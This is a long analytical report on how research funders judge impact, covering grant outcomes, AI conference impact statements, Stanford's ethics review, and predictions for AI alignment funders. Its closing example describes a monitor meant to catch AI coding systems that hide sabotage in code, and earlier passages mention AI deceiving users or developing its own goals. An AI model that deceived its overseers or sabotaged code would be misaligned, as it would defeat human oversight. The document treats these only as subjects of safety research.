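| Who does worse than they deserve | Researchers who are frank about uncertainty | Researchers whose sensible projects failed, are recent or left few records |
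| Can it help choose the project? | Yes | No, but it can inform later choices |

In the invented example, a favoured project has an 11% chance of a large impact. If 100 teams with equally good ideas win grants, about 11 succeed. A funder that gave its next grants only to those 11 would pass over 89 teams whose ideas had been just as promising. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects. Funding it may have been right even though nobody benefited.

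Older grants have had more time to produce benefits. Li, Azoulay and Sampat found that the older a grant was, the more likely it was to be linked to a patent, so comparing a 1985 grant with a 2005 one would mostly reflect the older grant's extra time. Their data may also be missing some patents. Universities are supposed to tell the government about patents that come from public grants, but some may fail to do so, which makes their research look less useful than it was. Poor records also weakened some early REF case studies.

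A project's results come too late to inform the decision to fund it, but they can show a funder which reviewers' forecasts to trust. The funder could ask reviewers how likely each project is to have a large impact, record their answers, and compare them with what happens. It would also have to fund some projects that reviewers disliked, to learn whether those do as well as the ones they favored.

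Such a test would need many projects. If the funder in the example backed 100 favoured projects and 100 others, and its reviewers were 70% accurate, it could expect about 11 large successes in the first group and two in the second. With 55% accuracy it could expect six and four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

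## What happened when AI researchers had to write impact statements?

When a leading AI conference made authors discuss the effects of their work on society, most wrote a short paragraph, and many stopped when the discussion became optional. A Stanford University panel that discussed risks with researchers before they received grants seems to have influenced their plans more, though the evidence comes mainly from the researchers themselves.

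The organisers of both schemes mainly wanted researchers to think about harm, which gave AI researchers a reason to play down risks. Funders usually ask about benefits, which applicants gain by overstating, so the schemes are poor evidence about exaggeration. They are better evidence about how much effort researchers make when asked to look beyond their own field, and whether the timing of the question matters.

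### The idea behind the rule

In 2018 a group of computer scientists proposed that peer reviewers require authors to discuss "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative" of their work. In *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) compared authors who described only the positive impacts to doctors who write about a treatment's benefits and ignore its side effects. Under the proposal, a researcher who wanted to automate a common task, for example, would have to consider the people who did it for a living.

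Hecht and colleagues thought conferences should still publish rigorous papers that seemed likely to do more harm than good. But they thought reviewers should be very critical of grant proposals for such research, because nobody is entitled to public money for research against the public interest. NSF's Broader Impacts section was already a suitable place to discuss these harms. They also expected boilerplate, but argued that even this would be better than papers that almost never mentioned harm.

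The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), where AI researchers publish much of their most prominent work, introduced mandatory impact statements in 2020. More than 9,000 submissions had to include a section on the work's possible consequences for society, good and bad. The section did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was highly theoretical could write that it was not applicable.

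The organisers asked reviewers to check whether the section was adequate but would not reject a paper because of it alone, so a weak statement carried little risk for an author. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the section or remove problematic data.

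### What authors wrote in 2020

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of authors in effect opted out, usually by writing that the section didn't apply to them. The rate was 25% for theory and 2% for applications. Many of the other theorists could have claimed the exemption but wrote a statement anyway.

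The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. Few teams could spare anyone for this. Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed authors for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020). Ashurst and colleagues report that just under half of the respondents had spent less than an hour on the statement, and the vast majority less than two. Only 16% had asked anyone outside the team for help. Some supporters of the rule said the most valuable part of writing a statement was the thinking it required.

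Authors wrote more readily about benefits than harms. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative". Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is crude, because an author can describe a benefit, such as helping hospitals, without using any of these words. But they also summarise a study by Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos, who read 300 of the statements and reached a similar conclusion. Some authors left out harms, denied that there were any, or mentioned them only briefly.

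Ashurst and colleagues suspected that some authors had confused the new section with the impact statements in grant applications, where funders want to hear about benefits. That is plausible, since many academics also apply for grants. But even authors who understood the instructions had a reason not to draw reviewers' attention to a serious risk.

In the sample of 300 statements, the most common concerns were bias (24%), reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 6% discussed jobs, although the automation of work had been one of Hecht and colleagues' main examples. Hullman (2024) recalled in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* that many statements were "fairly vacuous" and used words such as "privacy" or "fairness" without engaging with existing research on them.

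### What happened when the statement became optional

The 2021 organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that included a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors could answer "no". The organisers also strengthened ethics review.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Required, in its own section | Encouraged, anywhere in the paper |
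| Subject | Benefits and harms | Mainly harms |
| Page limit | Did not apply | Applied, but authors got an extra page |
| Could NeurIPS reject a paper on ethical grounds alone? | No | Yes |
| Accepted papers with a statement | 90% | 33% |

The 2021 share comes from *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022), which searched the papers for phrases such as "societal impact". The researchers checked a dozen of the papers without these phrases and found no missed discussions, but that sample is too small to rule out a fair number of misses. Even if a fifth of the papers without these phrases had discussed societal impact in other words, fewer than half of all papers would have covered it.

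Nobody seems to have made this comparison when Britain dropped Pathways to Impact. The organisers changed several things at once, but the simplest explanation for such a large fall is that many of the 2020 authors wrote a statement only because they had to.

Some authors still wrote statements, and Liu and colleagues analysed a random sample of 231 of the 768 they found. In 36%, authors discussed benefits, sometimes exclusively, although NeurIPS had asked about harms. In 14%, they warned of malicious users, and in 8% they said that theoretical work had no effect on society. Others left harms for practitioners or future research to address.

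Only 26 of the 231 statements (11%) included a proposal for reducing a harm, and only five (2%) described something the authors had already done about one. In one of those five, the authors pointed out that their more efficient algorithm would limit the environmental cost of training large models. Efficiency is a normal goal of AI research, so they might well have developed the algorithm anyway. Liu and colleagues worried that researchers who repeatedly wrote about harms beyond their control might become more convinced that they weren't responsible for them.

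### Did ethical criticism change the research?

Under the 2021 process, any reviewer could flag a paper, and ethics reviewers then joined the discussion. Authors could reply before an area chair (a senior reviewer) weighed the technical and ethical comments together. Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. The ethics reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, stayed private, so the public ones may give too favourable a picture.

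Ethics reviewers mostly asked for more text. They suggested additions in 67% of reviews and removals in 6%. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. One team promised to replace an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn. But NeurIPS only checked that authors had made the changes if it had accepted their paper conditionally.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined how authors responded to ethical concerns once reviewers no longer had power over them. The study used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading AI conference, because it publishes its rejected papers and their reviews. Reviewers had flagged 1,857 papers between 2022 and 2026 that were later rejected or withdrawn. The study traced 446 of these to a later version and checked whether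 the authors had addressed the ethical concern.

| What authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods or procedures, such as removing people's names from data | 76 | 17% |

Some of those 76 teams might have made the same changes without any criticism, and there was no comparison with unflagged papers to show how many. The count leaves out researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be the largest change. Some flags were probably mistaken, in which case the authors were right to change nothing.

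Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Typically only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so authors could reasonably hope that the next conference's reviewers would not mention it. Only three authors agreed to an interview, and one of them called peer review "really about an editorial process".

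Timing is probably a large part of the problem. By the time reviewers read a paper, the authors have usually collected their data and run most of their experiments. Adding a paragraph on privacy takes them an hour, but collecting the data again with proper consent takes perhaps months. Nishi and colleagues recommended that conferences review ethics earlier and require authors to disclose previous ethics flags when they resubmit.

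### The conference rules in 2026

NeurIPS has kept the checklist. NeurIPS (2025) told authors that they didn't need a section on broader impacts but should still consider potential harms. The current question covers benefits as well as harms, and authors who answer "no" or "not applicable" should explain why. NeurIPS (2026) told reviewers of papers on datasets and evaluation that a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection and that they should reward authors for being open about harms.

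An author can still satisfy the form with very little thought. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), a comparison of statistical models, justified its answer on societal impacts by calling the work "a deep benchmark analysis uncovering trends in model selection strategies and dataset regimes". That describes the paper but doesn't mention anyone it might help or hurt. One example can't show how common such answers are.

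Conferences on language processing use a similar checklist, based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. They began publishing the completed checklist with each accepted paper at the EMNLP conference in 2025, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers can now see careless answers, which may embarrass some authors into writing better ones.

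### Stanford asked before the research began

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review put a similar question to researchers before they received any money. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its first year, in which it worked with an AI institute that funds research at the university. The steps were:

1. Researchers submitted a short statement with their grant proposal. They described the risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and explained how they would design the project to reduce them.
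2. The institute judged the proposals on their merits as usual and chose those it wanted to fund.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each chosen proposal and its statement. They gave written comments and privately scored their level of concern from one to five.
4. The panel met to discuss the most worrying projects. It cleared some proposals and asked other teams to respond, sometimes more than once.
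5. The panel sent its recommendation to the institute, which then released the money.

The institute had already chosen the applicants and the panel did not rank them, so a team with a small risk gained no advantage over a team with a large one. This removed much of the competition that encourages grant applicants to inflate their claims. Researchers still had some reason to play down risks, since the panel could delay a grant or recommend against it. Early statements often named a danger and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for reducing the danger.

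The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and from ten of the 35 seeking smaller ones, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panellists raised a risk the researchers had not mentioned.

One large team planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and which students the data would represent. It also warned that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those who were easiest to engage and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups and work with experts on fairness in education.

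The panel got less from a team that wanted to detect stress in people at work. Employers or repressive governments could use such a device for surveillance. After several exchanges, the researchers promised to explain the importance of its privacy features in their papers, and the panel accepted this.

### How much did the discussions change?

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 smaller projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their research. All were willing to go through it again, but 37% of those the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if required.

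The interviews suggest a smaller effect so far. Of 16 researchers, four named a specific change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team was considering making privacy its main research question. Another six researchers expected the process to influence projects that had barely begun. Five reported no effect on their design, and the remaining researcher had already collected the data the panel was worried about.

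Some researchers valued knowing that someone would read their statements. One engineer's team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because "we don't want to be embarrassed". A researcher who had exchanged several responses with the panel said the last one felt "a little bit like busy work". Many researchers wanted more examples and clearer advice on which risks mattered most.

These results are encouraging but preliminary. The people who ran the review also evaluated it, some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea, and nobody had measured how the researchers approached ethics beforehand. The evaluation also came too early to show whether teams kept their promises or whether the review prevented any harm, though the organisers planned to ask for updates in the researchers' annual reports. Stanford's 58% isn't comparable with the 17% at ICLR, because the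 first is what researchers said about their plans and the second is what outsiders found in finished papers.

In 2021 Bernstein and colleagues were working with other Stanford funders to extend the review beyond AI, and they hoped other universities would copy it. The main obstacle to expanding the review was the academics' limited time. To save time, the panel read only the proposals the institute wanted to fund. Bernstein and colleagues thought staff or junior researchers could clear about half of those without the faculty panel, because many projects posed no substantial risk.

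## What does the record predict for funders of alignment research?

Alignment funders who ask for a theory of impact should expect many applicants to repeat the funders' own beliefs back to them. The question can still improve a project if someone who knows the field discusses the answer with the applicant before the plan is settled. No alignment funder appears to have tested the effects of its own question, so these predictions rest on evidence from other fields.

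### What alignment funders ask

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made more than $150 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice for trainee grantmakers. Its main call that year, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), had no impact section. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and staff warned that they might later ask how the project connected to the funder's two main worries. One was that AI agents of roughly human ability could develop goals of their own. The other was that today's safety methods could fail on systems far more capable than people.

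The same call listed 21 research areas. Staff starred the eight they were most eager to fund, marked three others as facing a high bar, and advised undecided applicants to choose a starred topic.

Coefficient Giving used the term "theory of change" in a separate call on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. According to its *Request for Proposals*, staff considered whether a project had a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe less likely or less severe, and whether the planned activities followed from that strategy. The call mostly concerned policy but also covered technical work such as testing models for dangerous abilities.

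The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, led the Alignment Project fund. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* listed five criteria, including whether a proposal was "actionable", which included "pathways for impact". UK Research and Innovation, which dropped Pathways to Impact in 2020, was among the fund's backers. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, but the institute did not expect to run a similar programme in 2026.

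The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. An earlier form, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, required charities to describe in one to three sentences their plan for improving humanity's long-term prospects. In its 2026 round, worth an estimated $20–40 million, SFF still required organisations that submitted several projects to give a distinct plan for impact for each. Evaluators had to skim every eligible application but did not have to assess each one fully.

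Other funders ask for less. Lightcone Commons, a platform that connects donors with projects, has four required sections on its *Apply for funding* page: what applicants are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistics. Applicants can explain their impact in the first two, but they don't have to.

The Long-Term Future Fund supports work on risks to humanity's future. According to its description in Granted AI, a grants directory, organisations must rely on indirect signs of success, such as progress on relevant questions. The description adds that there is "no robust way of knowing" whether such progress improves the long-term future.

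| Call or fund | How it judges the answer | What it checks later |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, governance call | Staff weigh it with track record, judgement and other factors, without fixed points | Staff often start with one or two years of funding and look for evidence of success before renewing |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | Applicants must pass all five criteria, and some partner funders may add scores | Staff check milestones before monthly payments and compare a final report with the agreed outcomes |
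| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Evaluators give the whole application a numerical value | Evaluators in a later round revalue some early grants |

Unusually, SFF later adjusts recommenders' budgets according to how other evaluators value their grants. About 40 people, called speculators, can recommend quick grants from budgets that the fund assigns them. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives the example of Alice, who recommends a $50,000 grant from her $200,000 budget. In the next main round, other evaluators decide that the grant was worth $33,000 on their scale. If Tallinn has chosen to credit speculators with three times that value, Alice gets $99,000 added to her remaining $150,000, which gives her $249,000 to recommend.

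This gives Alice a reason to choose carefully, which most grant reviewers lack. But her budget depends on what other evaluators think of the grant, perhaps only months later, so she does well by predicting their opinions, whether or not the research helps anyone.

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an NSF programme that Open Philanthropy partly funded, combined the two traditions. Because NSF ran the competition, its reviewers had to judge AI safety proposals on Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts. AI safety, the programme's subject, is itself a benefit to society, yet an applicant could still have addressed Broader Impacts with a summer school. Nobody seems to have counted how many winners relied on safety itself and how many on training and outreach, though NSF publishes the award abstracts, which would allow such a count.

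### What alignment researchers say about the question

Alignment researchers argued about theories of impact well before most of these calls. In 2022 Neel Nanda published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, a list of reasons people gave for thinking that studying AI models' internal workings would make AI safer. One was that it might reveal when a model was deceiving its users. A year later Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through these reasons in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* and argued that most of them failed or that other research could reach the same goal more easily.

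That exchange is a good argument for writing down theories of impact. Segerie could criticize specific steps because Nanda had listed them, and a young researcher could read both pieces before choosing a topic. But Nanda and Segerie wrote in public with no grant at stake, whereas a grant applicant who lists the weak steps in her plan gives an evaluator reasons to reject it.

*grant applications and grand narratives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that application forms make people choose between exaggerating their impact and going unfunded, and push projects to grow beyond their best size. Evaluators can't correct for people who find the form so intimidating that they never apply. The essay also claims that the habit of exaggerating weakens "the barriers to lying in the future", though it doesn't claim that the damage to people's honesty is enormous.

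The essay's remedy is a form that leaves room for uncertainty and modest goals. Many funders instead urge everyone to apply, which, according to the essay, wastes the time of evaluators and of applicants whose projects will never win. Open Philanthropy encouraged wide application in 2025, asking researchers to "have a low bar" for submitting a summary. A 300-word limit keeps the waste small but leaves little room for applicants to express doubts.

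SFF's earlier form came closer to the remedy, because applicants had to say how confident they were in their spending plan, with percentages if possible. They did not have to do this for their plan for impact, where the uncertainty is usually much greater.

Coefficient Giving suggests a more modest test for research projects, which is whether any of the most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. A researcher can answer that without claiming to prevent a catastrophe. Funders can also use it to identify projects whose results wouldn't change what anyone does, although some basic research would fail the test and still prove useful.

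### Where the comparison with public funders breaks down

Evaluators at an alignment funder are unlikely to neglect impact as many NSF reviewers did. An NSF panel can ignore Broader Impacts and still fund excellent science, which is the agency's main job, but an alignment funder that ignores impact has no reason to prefer an alignment project to one on faster image compression. Because impact matters more to the alignment funder's decision, applicants also gain more by tailoring their claims about it.

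Alignment grantmakers often know the research well. According to MATS, two programme officers at Coefficient used to do technical safety research, and the team also pitches neglected work to potential grantees. Such grantmakers may have met the applicant, read her earlier papers and recently seen similar proposals, so they are much harder to fool than a chemist judging a plan for a museum exhibition.

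The drawback is that applicants have few other funders to turn to. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of the field's funding depends on the fortunes of AI companies, through their employees, the OpenAI Foundation and a few donors who have invested in AI. An alignment researcher writes her application knowing that she may have to leave the field if she disagrees with two or three funders, whereas a British chemist who disagrees with one research council can try a charity or a company.

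Reputations also matter because the field is small. A researcher who exaggerates may meet the same grantmaker next year, and the grantmaker may ask a former colleague about her. This restrains newcomers less, and both Coefficient and the Alignment Project have encouraged newcomers to apply.

Checking results is harder than in most fields, because the best outcome may be a disaster that doesn't happen. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 1% a year without a safety method and 0.5% with it. The chance of five years with no disaster would be about 95% without the method and 97.5% with it, so those quiet years would be almost no evidence that the method worked. A funder has to look at earlier steps, such as whether companies use the method and whether it catches planted faults.

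Alignment funders also can't wait long for full evidence of a project's impact. In 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, which is less time than health research usually takes to produce benefits. Projects that AISI funded directly were meant to last only four to six months, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). But a company can adopt a new monitoring method within weeks, so a funder may learn sooner than a medical charity whether anyone uses the work.

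### Applicants will overstate their chances of success

Judging by the record, some alignment applicants will very likely claim more than they believe, especially when many strong proposals compete and nobody checks the claims later. They face the same incentive that led honest applicants to exaggerate in the hypothetical competition for 20 grants. In Chubb's interviews, some academics admitted to exaggerating, though nobody knows how many do.

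Applicants for alignment funding will probably exaggerate their project's chance of making a difference more than the size of the problem. A chemist who wants to sound important has to invent a large benefit, but an alignment researcher can honestly say that a great deal is at stake, since many experts agree that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose one applicant claims a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and another claims one in 10,000. Taken literally, these claims make the first project worth ten times as much. No track record could show which applicant was right, or whether either was, so a funder that rewards the larger number will favor the more confident applicant.

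Many applicants sincerely believe large claims about their work, so some apparent exaggeration will be optimism. Expert grantmakers can also set aside an applicant's estimate and examine the reasoning behind it. Confidence is therefore low that inflated claims will often change which applicants a funder like Coefficient supports. The risk is greater where evaluators skim a few sentences or a large panel adds up scores. Funders could measure the problem by asking applicants anonymously, after the decision, how likely they really thought their project was to succeed.

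### Applications will move towards the funder's views

This prediction is the safest because funders have come close to announcing it. Coefficient Giving told applicants that knowing the broad perspective behind its AI grants would probably improve their odds, though it also expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. A researcher who reads that advice and a list of starred topics has good reason to consider both.

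The EU's project descriptions also moved further towards the Commission's priorities than the resulting papers did. Proposals written with more AI use were closer to what agencies had recently funded. AI systems can now read every published grant from a small group of funders in minutes.

Convergence helps if the funder is right, but it risks everyone making the same mistake. Open Philanthropy warned that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and wasn't meant to rank what mattered most.

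Suppose a funder can support 20 projects, and each approach to alignment has a 30% chance of being workable. If all 20 projects follow one approach, the chance that they all fail is 70%. If the funder spreads them over five unrelated approaches, the chance that every approach fails is about 17%. Even if one approach has a 30% chance and the other four have only 10% each, spreading the projects reduces the chance of total failure from 70% to 46%. Real approaches often share assumptions, and four projects may achieve less on an approach than 20 would, so the true gain from spreading them is smaller.

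The effect would be weaker if funders disagreed with one another or invited proposals outside their listed topics. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits and describes directions the company finds promising, but calls the list "non-exhaustive on purpose". Such a line is easy to include, but applicants will believe it only if unusual projects win grants.

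We have high confidence that applications will converge and moderate confidence that the research itself will. A funder could check the first prediction by comparing the applications it receives before and after it publishes a list of favourite topics.

### Wording will change more than topics

Relabelling is particularly easy in alignment because the field is loosely defined. A computer scientist who studies how small changes to an image confuse a classifier can describe the same project as research on making AI systems resist manipulation. That description may be fair, but she can adopt it without changing her experiments.

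Evidence from medical research suggests that a question on a form won't change what established scientists study, since Myers found that even large sums changed it only slightly. Alignment differs in three ways. Researchers who change topic mostly need computing time and access to models, rather than new animals or laboratory equipment. Many applicants are young and have not settled on a speciality. Grantmakers also approach people directly to suggest topics. Open Philanthropy reported seeing many researchers switch into safety and do good work, although it did not say how many would have switched anyway.

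So asking for a theory of impact will, on its own, mostly change how researchers describe their work (moderate confidence). Money for a chosen topic, or a conversation with a grantmaker about a neglected problem, should do more to change what they work on. Coefficient Giving seems to be moving in that direction. When it closed its governance call, it said it would devote more staff time to finding critical gaps itself, and in September 2026 it was looking for founders of new organisations to fill such gaps through *Project Tailwind*.

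The prediction would look wrong if researchers who had to include a theory of impact in their applications later published on noticeably different topics from similar researchers who applied to funders that didn't ask for one.

### Interpretability changed direction without a form

Interpretability researchers have changed topics considerably while openly arguing about whether their work was useful. For several years, many hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, and understand them fully. A popular tool was the sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into pieces that a person can try to name.

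In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that these tools did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and said it would give them lower priority. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues on the team explained a wider change. They would start from problems that mattered for the safety of advanced AI, test their progress on measurable tasks, and use the simplest method that worked. Researchers could still follow their curiosity if they set a time limit.

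The team therefore changed what it studied, not just how it described the work. Explicit reasoning about impact was part of the change, which suggests that such reasoning can influence research. But the researchers chose to do this themselves after seeing disappointing results. They could test the alternatives on their employer's models and didn't have to persuade a panel. An applicant filling in a form lacks this evidence unless she has already done the experiments.

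The case also shows how hard it is to tell who influenced whom. In early 2025 Coefficient had starred practical applications of interpretability but not most other work on models' internals. Its grantmakers and DeepMind's researchers may have influenced each other, or they may have reached similar views separately after reading the same disappointing papers.

The change may be right for DeepMind, but it makes the long-term work the team has cut back more dependent on outside funders. If those funders score every application on how soon it will produce useful results, they will turn down the same work.

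### Thinking about impact will help most in conversation

Some researchers will improve their projects because a funder made them think about who would use the results. The most relevant evidence is Stanford's review of research risks, which seems to have influenced researchers' plans more than the written statements at NeurIPS did.

The Alignment Project had a stage that resembles Stanford's review. Shortlisted applicants worked for about three or four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who could question their aims, methods and likely problems. Sponsors helped choose the shortlist but did not sit on the final panel, so applicants could admit weaknesses to them with less fear of losing the grant. However, sponsors also had good reason to steer applicants towards what the panel would like.

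Writing alone takes so little time that it needn't help much to be worthwhile. Coefficient Giving suggested that applicants spend no more than an hour on the first form. If 1,000 applicants each spent an hour, the total would be about seven months of one person's working time. That time would be well spent if it led even two or three of them to drop a pointless project.

There is moderate confidence that a conversation at this stage improves projects, but low confidence that a written answer alone does. Many alignment researchers chose the field because they worry about AI and have thought about impact for years, so they may learn nothing new from the question. Others will have a chatbot write their answer. Newcomers from other fields would probably benefit most. A funder could test whether the conversation helps by giving half its shortlisted applicants a one-hour call about their theory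 of impact, then asking outside experts who don't know which applicants had the call to compare the final plans.

### Grantmakers will reject bad plans better than they pick the best ones

An expert can spot some flaws in a theory of impact in a few minutes. For example, an applicant may propose a safety test that AI companies already run, or a method that works only if companies give outsiders access they have always refused. Judging which of ten sensible plans will matter most is far harder, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's reviewers made their largest errors about the proposals they liked best.

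This prediction deserves moderate confidence. Alignment grantmakers may know their subject better than typical reviewers, but a theory of impact also requires them to forecast how companies and governments will behave. AI could eventually help. A commenter on Chen's questions wrote that AI systems were already superhuman at forecasting, though predicting whether a research project will matter is harder than most forecasting.

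SFF may hold useful data on how often evaluators agree about the same project, because its earlier application form required charities to let evaluators publish their numerical ratings anonymously. Checking whether the evaluators were right would take longer.

### One proposal under three designs

A computer scientist asks for $300,000 over 18 months to build a monitor for AI systems that write software. The monitor would read a system's internal activity and warn engineers when the system was hiding a flaw in the code it wrote. Her theory of impact has three steps: the monitor works on new models, a company adopts it, and engineers stop an attack they would otherwise have missed. Privately, she gives the first step a 40% chance and the second a 25% chance if the first succeeds, so she puts the chance of reaching adoption at 10%.

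Suppose evaluators give each impact statement up to five points. An applicant could write that her project has a 10% chance of adoption, but a rival with a similar project writes that his monitor "will enable companies to detect sabotage" and gets the higher score. An evaluator who knows the field might notice that he never says which company would switch to it or why, but one reading 100 applications might miss this.

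The funder could improve this design by asking for the chance of each step separately and grading the reasons for each estimate rather than how high it is. Her estimate of 25% would then count in her favour if she explained that she had spoken to two security teams and that one had refused to run anything that slowed its systems.

Under **Heilmeier questions with milestones**, the funder gives the researcher $100,000 for each six-month stage and stops if her monitor fails a test. After six months, the monitor must catch 70% of the flaws that testers planted and wrongly flag no more than 1% of honest code. After 12 months, it must do as well on a model released since she began. In the final six months, a company tries it. If she has a 50% chance of passing the first test and a 40% chance of passing both, the funder will spend an average of $190,000 instead of $300,000. After paying for staff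 who understand the tests, it can spend the remaining savings on other projects.

She could pass the exam and still fail to help. Suppose only one in 100,000 pieces of code contains real sabotage. A monitor that meets her target would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 pieces and have a 70% chance of catching the real one. No company would accept that unless it could check the alarms with very little effort. A good grantmaker would notice this before approving the exam. A system that testers have trained to hide flaws may also differ internally from one that learned to hide them by itself, and neither she nor the grantmaker can fully solve that problem in advance.

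In a retrospective review, the funder makes an ordinary grant and examines the result two years after it ends. The reviewer asks several companies which monitors they use and where the ideas came from before mentioning the grantee's method. If one company adopted that method but would have built something similar six months later, the grantee's work gave it six months of extra protection. The benefit is easy to describe if the monitor caught an attempt at sabotage in that time, but if it caught nothing, the reviewer can't tell whether any sabotage was attempted.

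This design gives her the least reason to exaggerate at the start, provided that the funder uses the review when she applies again. But it doesn't help the funder choose between her and her rival now, and companies may be using very different systems by the time the review arrives. The reviewer could also miss her most useful result. If the monitor had failed and she had published the reasons, no company would remember her name, even though she might have saved another team a year by keeping them from trying the same thing.
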